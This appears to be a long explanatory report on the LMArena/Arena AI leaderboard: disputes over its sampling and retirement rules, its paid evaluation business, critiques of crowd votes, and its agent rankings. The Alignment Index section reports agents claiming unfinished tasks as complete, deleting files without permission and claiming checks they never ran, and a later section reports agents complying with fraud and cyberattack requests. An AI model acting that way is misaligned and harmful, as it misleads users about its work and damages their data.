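Testing more private variants gives a provider a larger share of prompts. Cohere's share rose from 5.9% to 19.4% when it went from one variant to three. The share also depends on how often each model is sampled. The researchers recorded a daily maximum of 34% of battles for a single Google or OpenAI model, compared with 3.3% for Reka. If they spread their 5,800 battles evenly over three months, they had only about 65 a day, and the highest of many small daily samples tends to overstate a model's usual rate.

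LMArena objected most sharply to another figure in the paper, the 8.8% that went to open-source models. The company said that its official statistics put open models at 40.9%, and that the researchers had left out open-weight models such as Llama and Gemma. But the 8.8% refers to 41 models whose weights, code and data are all public, and Singh and colleagues reported open-weight models separately. Together the two groups come to 38.5%, close to LMArena's own number, so the two sides differed mainly in how they used the word "open". When Angelopoulos discussed the dispute on its podcast, Latent Space wrote in the show notes that the company's reply had "demolished" the paper's factual errors, and gave the sampling of open and closed models as an example, though the reply corrected very little on that point.

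Even after this is cleared up, an imbalance remains, since proprietary models received 61.4% of the data. If the 119 models outside the two open groups were all proprietary, each received on average about 1.7 times as much data as an open one. LMArena said that it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience, and that the biggest laboratories often have several of the best. This policy is sensible for a website that needs visitors to come back, but it differs from the rule the team proposed in its 2024 paper, which would have chosen pairs according to how much could be learned from another vote. Singh and colleagues saw no sign that the site was using that rule.

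Extra battles make a Bradley–Terry score more certain but do not by themselves raise it. Getting more data than its competitors raises a provider's score only if the provider can learn from the additional questions and votes.

### Training on the Arena's questions

Singh and colleagues tested this on a small Cohere model with 7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a language model. They trained three copies the same way, except that Arena data made up 0%, 30% or 70% of the training examples. Each copy answered the 500 English prompts in ArenaHard, a test the Arena team built from difficult user questions. GPT-4o compared the answers with those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. To check more general ability, the researchers also gave the copies MMLU, a multiple-choice exam.

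| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate on ArenaHard rose 112% in relative terms, while the MMLU score hardly changed. The researchers took this as evidence of overfitting. LMArena replied that ArenaHard is a fixed set of questions judged by an AI rather than by human votes, so the experiment could not show a 112% gain on the Arena itself. The researchers accepted part of this objection in their NeurIPS abstract, which now describes the gain as one on ArenaHard, "a test set from the arena distribution".

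ArenaHard is relevant because its rankings of models closely match the Arena's. But that match holds for models in general, and it might not hold for models trained on similar questions. Under the rating formula, going from 23.5% to 49.9% would equal a gain of about 200 points, and nobody has shown that the training would raise a model's rating with human voters by that much. The MMLU result is also weaker evidence of overfitting than it appears, because a model could become much better at answering ordinary requests without learning any more of the facts that a multiple-choice exam tests. A fairer check would have used a different set of open-ended questions with human judges.

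The researchers had better evidence against the claim that the Arena's questions are always fresh. They examined 197,217 single-question conversations that the site had sent to Cohere's models between November 2024 and April 2025. About a fifth were duplicates or near-duplicates, and 7.3% of the prompts from December reappeared word for word in January. A company with a large sample of one month's questions would therefore have already seen some of the questions asked the next month. Singh and colleagues thought providers were probably using such data, but they had no direct evidence of it.

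### Retired models

The platform's public code listed 47 models as retired. By checking which models still appeared in battles, Singh and colleagues found that 205 of 243 had almost or entirely stopped appearing. The rate was modestly higher for open-weight (87.8%) and open-source (89%) models than for proprietary ones (80%). The researchers also wrote that open models made up 66% of the silent retirements, but their own rates imply just over half, if the 119 models not classed as open were proprietary.

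A retired model's score is based on old battles, but the mix of questions changes after it leaves. Non-English prompts rose from 23.9% of the total in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. "The Leaderboard Illusion" simulated how such a change could affect rankings, using four models and two kinds of task. Model B beat model D 90% of the time on one task but only 20% of the time on the other. The first 1,000 battles used mostly the task that suited B, and the next 1,000 used mostly the one that suited D. When D was retired at the halfway point, it missed the battles that would have helped its score. Its rank and model A's fell, while B's and C's rose.

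Another simulation ran 2,000 battles between seven models of known strength. The calculation ranked them correctly when any model could be paired with any other, but put the four weaker models in the wrong order when the researchers allowed only a few pairings.

Both simulations show how retiring models can damage a Bradley–Terry ranking, but the researchers chose the models' strengths and pairings, and they did not show that the actual leaderboard had been distorted in this way. LMArena could test for this by putting some retired models back into battles, as it had done with the old version of GPT-4 in 2023. In its reply, LMArena did not dispute the number of retired models or the simulations, and it promised to be clearer about which models it had retired.

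### What the founders promised and what they did

Singh and colleagues made five recommendations. The founders accepted some of the demands for openness but rejected the limits on what providers could do.

| Recommendation | Founders' response in 2025 | Later policy |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the scores of all private variants, with no withdrawals | Mark some scores as "provisional" after release | Test results stay private; scores are "preliminary" at first |
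| Cap private variants, for example at three at a time | State openly that every provider may test several | Stated, with no fixed cap |
| Retire equal shares of proprietary, open-weight and open-source models | Explain more clearly how models are retired | No equal shares |
| Choose pairs so as to reduce uncertainty | Defended showing the best models more often | Usually equal chances for public models, with adjustments |
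| List every retired model | Promised | Public list since June 2025 |

LMArena soon revised its *Chatbot Arena Policy*. Under the 2025 revision, all providers may test several model variants, subject to the system's limits, and the site records retired models in a public list from 15 June 2025.

The site first promised to label a score provisional only if the provider had tested more than ten models in parallel, and to remove the label after 2,000 new votes. A provider with exactly ten variants would have avoided the label. If those ten were identical and had 3,000 votes each, the top scorer would still have looked about 10 points better than it was. The later rule, in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, is stricter. The score of any model that the site tested anonymously counts as preliminary until enough people have voted on it after its release. The provider still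 receives its test results privately and can withdraw a variant. Readers can see that a score is new, but not how many other variants the company tried, which is the information Willison had asked for.

The company moved some way towards its critics on sampling. Under Arena's policy, as updated on 30 April 2026, public models typically have equal chances of appearing, with adjustments. At least one model in every battle must be public, and at least 20% of battles must involve only public models. Unreleased models can therefore still appear in up to 80% of battles.

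Arena's rules for retiring models became vaguer. The December 2024 policy had set thresholds, such as 3,000 votes and two newer models in the same series, and Singh and colleagues had complained that its wording was too ambiguous for outsiders to check. The 2026 policy only gives examples of why Arena might retire a model, such as a newer model in the series or cheaper and better models from several other providers. Outsiders can now see which models have been retired, but they have less basis for judging whether a retirement followed the rules.

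## A paid evaluator of the companies it ranks, September 2025 to December 2026

On 16 September 2025 LMArena began selling its first commercial product, a service called AI Evaluations, to the companies whose models it ranks. Within a year the service had made LMArena a large company. Gifts from model providers had already caused concern, and the question now was about providers as paying customers.

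### What the company sells

A customer of AI Evaluations gets a detailed account of how a model performs with the site's visitors. TBPN Digest's *LM Arena raises $150M at $1.7B valuation* (2026) likens it to a "full body scan", with separate results for mathematics, coding, following instructions and longer conversations. According to LMArena's *AI Evaluations*, customers also get a contract with fixed delivery dates and a sample of the underlying feedback so they can check the results. The company offered the service to AI laboratories, developers and businesses that use AI, and promised flexible prices for open-weight models and nonprofits.

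The public ranking, the battles and the models stayed free to use. The company said it would apply the same method to every model, including those "awaiting release". This suggests that a provider can pay for private tests of the kind "The Leaderboard Illusion" criticized.

By December 2025 the service had reached $30 million in annualized revenue, or $2.5 million a month. It was less than four months old, so it probably took in under $10 million that year. The investor Felicis wrote that the company was on track to exceed $25 million "in revenue by year-end", which makes sense only as an annualized rate.

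On 6 January 2026 LMArena announced a $150 million round led by Felicis and UC Investments. The round valued the company at $1.7 billion, almost three times its seed-round valuation. Kalita reported for Reuters that the money would go towards running the platform, research and hiring technical staff. On 28 January the company shortened its name to Arena.

Annualized revenue reached $100 million in June. Arena (2026) put its audience at more than 10 million users a month, up from the 3 million it had reported at the launch of AI Evaluations. Angelopoulos complained that many people did not realize the company made money and "still see us as like an open-source project". He also qualified the revenue figure. The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) reports that customers pay for what they use, so the revenue does not recur as subscription revenue does. A laboratory that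 finishes a round of testing, or dislikes its results, can order less.

In October Arena raised another $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion. Lightspeed and Khosla Ventures led the round, and the venture arms of Salesforce and Dell joined it, according to HedgeCo.Net's *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). Arena said only that its annualized revenue had passed $100 million, as it had already announced in June, so it is hard to tell how fast the business grew over the summer. The new valuation was at most 31 times annualized revenue, down from about 57 times in January.

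### Paying customers and a neutral ranking

The charge against Arena is that it makes its money from companies that want to rank highly and also decides how to rank them. The founders' answer is what they call "structural neutrality". The company made this more specific in its launch announcement for AI Evaluations, where it promised to evaluate all publicly released models by the same method "regardless of any commercial interest". Customers pay for analysis, and public votes determine the rankings.

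The company also still has the commercial reason to stay neutral that it had at its founding. TBPN Digest argued that even a nine-figure payment for first place would not be worth the loss of trust. This is a good argument against outright bribery, which nobody has alleged and people would probably notice. It is weaker against small favours, because a choice about which models to retire, or how often to show a new one, can help a customer without being identifiable as a sale.

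Arena's only direct competitor, a start-up called Yupp, closed in March 2026, so a laboratory unhappy with its rank has no similar crowd to turn to. That should make it easier for Arena to publish unwelcome results. But Angelopoulos said that Arena competes "for the same dollar" as Mercor, Surge and Scale AI, which sell human judgments that laboratories use to improve their models. If a laboratory can spend the same budget with any of them, part of Arena's business is helping its customers improve their models.

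Arena has itself shown that its data can help a model climb its rankings. *How to Post-Train Text-to-Image Models* (Arena, October 2026) described training image generators on 5 million Arena votes, together with scores for meeting written criteria. One of them, FLUX.2-dev, rose to second place on the live ranking, which is based on real people's votes. "The Leaderboard Illusion" had shown something similar for text, but only on a fixed test with an AI judge. The written criteria may have contributed some of the gain, and results for images may not apply to text, but the result makes it more plausible that a company with plenty of Arena data can raise its rank by training on it. Paying customers receive samples of that data, which may be too small to train on but still show a provider what voters like.

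Outsiders can check some of this. In December 2025 the company published Arena-Rank, the code that turns votes into scores, and in April 2026 it released the full history of its rankings. Anyone with a set of votes can check the scores by recomputing them, and anyone can look for sudden jumps in the historical tables. Neither release shows which of the ranked companies pay Arena, how much they pay, or how many private variants they tested. The launch announcement didn't provide for an outside auditor either. Arena funds independent research on evaluation through a programme for academics. This is useful, but some of the people best placed to criticize the company will have received funding from it.

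Since February 2026 Arena has also had its own product to promote, a router called Max that passes each prompt to whichever model should handle it best. Arena built Max from its users' votes. In October the company used results from its own agent tests to advertise a new version, saying that it matched the leading models at 37% lower cost (Arena, 2026).

### Surge AI's case against the votes

Surge AI, which Angelopoulos named as a competitor, argued that the votes themselves are a poor measure of models. It reviewed 500 votes from the leaderboard and disagreed with 52% of them. It said visitors skim for two seconds and pick the answer that looks better, so a provider can climb the leaderboard with longer answers, bold headings and emojis.

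In one of its examples, a question about cake pans, the winning answer treated a 9-inch round pan as equal in size to a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one. The losing answer correctly pointed out the difference, since the round pan has an area of about 64 square inches and the rectangular one has 117. In another case, voters preferred an answer that put a line from *The Wizard of Oz* in the wrong scene.

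Surge AI's heading for this evidence, "52% Wrong", overstates it. Careful people also often disagree when two models are close or the request is a matter of taste. Visitors can also vote for a tie or mark both answers as bad, which makes exact agreement less likely. The 52% can't be read as an error rate without knowing how often Surge AI's own reviewers agree with each other. The Arena team's 2024 study found higher agreement between experts and the crowd, but that result is a poor comparison because it came from lopsided matches.

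Random mistakes would also do less damage than Surge AI suggests, because they shrink the gaps between models but tend not to change their order. The mistakes in the examples are more worrying because they all favor the confident, well-formatted answer, a bias that more votes can't correct. Style control removes some of the advantage of length and formatting, but it has no term for stating a false claim confidently.

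In 2026 Surge AI launched a rival ranking, Antidote, in which specialists grade answers in their own fields and can spend hours on one response. The launch post describes an Arena user who asked how to turn $1,200 into $12 billion in five years. A five-year plan with a growth table beat an answer explaining that this was mathematically impossible. The post also cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's desire to lead the Arena helped produce the flattering version of ChatGPT that caused trouble in 2025. It quotes a memo in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "we should be at the top of things like LM arena".

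Surge AI has an interest in persuading laboratories to pay for experts, and it picked the examples. Experts are also slow and expensive, and a small panel has its own tastes. But on factual questions, someone who checks the citations is a better judge than someone who doesn't. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, raised a related concern, citing research that a high Arena ranking may partly reflect adaptation to the platform.

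Arena came closest to answering the criticism in July 2026, when it launched a ranking that combines voters' preferences with the factual accuracy of the answers. In doing so it conceded part of the criticism, since a separate measure of accuracy would be unnecessary if voters reliably noticed errors. Arena has also defended human judges against cheaper AI judges. In September it reported that AI judges prefer their own answers 70% more often than people do. Its founders' group had found only a hint of this bias in 2023.

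Arena has meanwhile automated some of the voting. Since 30 July, a system called AutoEval has scored new models immediately, before enough people have voted on them. It uses reward models, which are trained on Arena's past votes to predict which answer a person would prefer. If voters favour confident but wrong answers, AutoEval will probably learn to favour them too.

### Agent Mode

A vote between two answers suits short replies better than agents' work, because an agent may spend an hour writing and running code, and few visitors will inspect two finished projects line by line. On 4 June 2026 Arena introduced Agent Mode, in which a model works through a task with tools such as web search and a command line. In *Empowering Users to Get More Done With Agent Mode*, Arena told users that data from their tasks would feed a public ranking.

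People soon used it for real work. In one week, Arena (2026) recorded 160,480 tasks, of which 17.5% were for writing code and 10.8% were for research. The agents wrote about 40 million lines of code and made about 2 million tool calls that week.

The ranking drew at first on five signals from these sessions:

- Confirmed success: whether the user finally pressed the approve or the disapprove button for a task.
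- Praise versus complaint: whether the user's messages contained more of one or the other.
- Steerability: whether the user accepted the agent's fix after correcting it.
- Bash recovery: how many further commands the agent needed after one of its own commands failed. (Bash is a common command-line program.)
- Tool hallucination: whether the agent tried to use a tool that does not exist.

Nobody compares two agents side by side in this system. Arena assigns the models at random and compares what happens in their sessions. Random assignment matters because people who choose an expensive model probably bring it harder problems, which would make it look worse than it is. With enough random sessions, each model gets a similar mix of tasks and users. For each signal, Arena then calculates:

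effect of a model = its average result − the average of all the models' results

Suppose three models succeed on 70%, 60% and 50% of tasks. The baseline is 60%, so their effects are +10, 0 and −10 percentage points. Each model normally counts equally in the baseline, however many sessions it had. Arena originally averaged the effects across the five signals to get the overall ranking. It also gives recent sessions more weight, so the scores stay current as new models arrive.

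This answers some of the old objections to the votes. An agent that can't fix its own failed command loses points however nicely it writes. But three of the five signals still depend on how the user reacts, and random assignment can't correct for data that goes missing afterwards. If people who get bad work tend to leave without pressing a button, a weak model will look better than it should.

On 18 November Arena revised the ranking and renamed it the Agent Arena Index. Arena's help page now lists four signals: task completion, praise versus complaint, steerability and bash reliability. Arena's *Coding Index* (2026), a version for programming, covered more than a million sessions by 22 November. It had 69 entries, counting different effort settings of one model separately. These are some of the leading ones:

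| Model and setting | Coding Index | Task completion score | Median cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Max) | 1,487 | 1,338 | $33.11 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Max) | 1,380 | 1,334 | $8.60 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (Max) | 1,329 | 1,346 | $8.38 |
| Gemini 4 Neon (xHigh) | 1,327 | 1,303 | $4.55 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (Max) | 1,313 | 1,277 | $5.53 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (High) | 1,291 | 1,293 | $2.17 |

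Claude Fable 5.2 leads the index by 107 points, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 scores slightly higher on completing the task, at about a quarter of the cost. Fable's lead must therefore come from the other three signals, two of which measure how people respond to the agent. Whether Fable is the best coding agent depends on how much those signals should count, and a buyer might well prefer a cheaper agent.

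### The Alignment Index

When Arena studied its agent sessions, it found cases it called "bluffing", in which an agent left part of a job undone and presented the result as complete. A user who didn't notice the missing work would press approve, and the false claim would count as a success.

The Arena Alignment Index, published on 8 October 2026, is meant to measure this kind of behaviour. It compares 27 models across 90,000 agent sessions. Arena's *Product Changelog* (2026) names the index's three measures, and the Chinese technology site IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026) explains them. An unauthorized action is one the user did not ask the agent to take. False attribution means crediting a statement or fact to the wrong source. Deceptive completion means the agent claims to have finished a task when it has not.

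Arena reported that models had improved from one generation to the next, but that even the best still deleted files without permission and claimed to have run checks they had not run. Several OpenAI models took top places in the preliminary ranking, while Claude Opus 5.5 came sixth and Claude Fable ninth. Arena announced the index on the same day as its $200 million funding round. It argued that fixed tests stop working once a model can tell it is being tested. Ordinary sessions avoid much of that problem because the user wants the work done.

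They are hard to judge, however. If a user asks an agent to tidy up a project and it deletes some old files, it may be unclear whether the user authorized that. A session's record can show that a claim was false, but it can't easily show whether the model had the information to know better, as the word "deceptive" implies. People could hardly have read 90,000 sessions closely, so software presumably did most of the sorting. If that software was a language model from one of the ranked companies, Arena's finding about AI judges and their own answers would be a reason for caution.

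The index also can't rank models finely, because it averages only about 3,300 sessions per model. If a model fails in 1% of its sessions, the margin of error on that rate is roughly 0.35 percentage points, so the data could not reliably separate it from a model that fails in 1.3%. In addition, an agent that attempts more has more chances to overstep, and one that stops to ask permission at every turn could score well while getting little done.

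Users have had more to lose since 27 October, when Arena let them connect Agent Mode to services including Gmail and Google Drive. Less than three weeks earlier, Arena had reported that agents deleted files without permission.

### Dangerous requests

The Alignment Index concerns agents that go beyond what a user wants. On 3 December Arena published a separate ranking of how well agents refuse harmful requests. *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes the method. From 180,000 real conversations, Arena took 735 requests involving cyberattacks, fraud or invasion of privacy. It gave each request to 15 open-weight models five times, in an isolated environment with no internet connection, and had other models judge whether the agent had actually helped.

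On average the models complied in about 15% of runs. Inkling 2 Small, from the American company Thinking Machines, complied least often, at 3.6%, and MiniMax's M3.1 Flash most often, at 44.2%. Models complied more often with fraud (18.9%) than with cyberattacks (11.6%). Agents that began by using a tool complied 26.9% of the time, compared with 2.1% for those that began by writing a reply.

M3.1 Flash complied at least once in five attempts on 68.3% of the requests. If every attempt had carried the same 44.2% chance of compliance, the figure would have been about 95%. So the model refuses some requests fairly consistently and complies with others almost every time, and retrying a request it usually refuses would help less than the average suggests.

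Arena called the ranking a preview. The tests involved no human user who might press the agent after a refusal. Arena also left out proprietary models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini, which it says it will test next by the same method.
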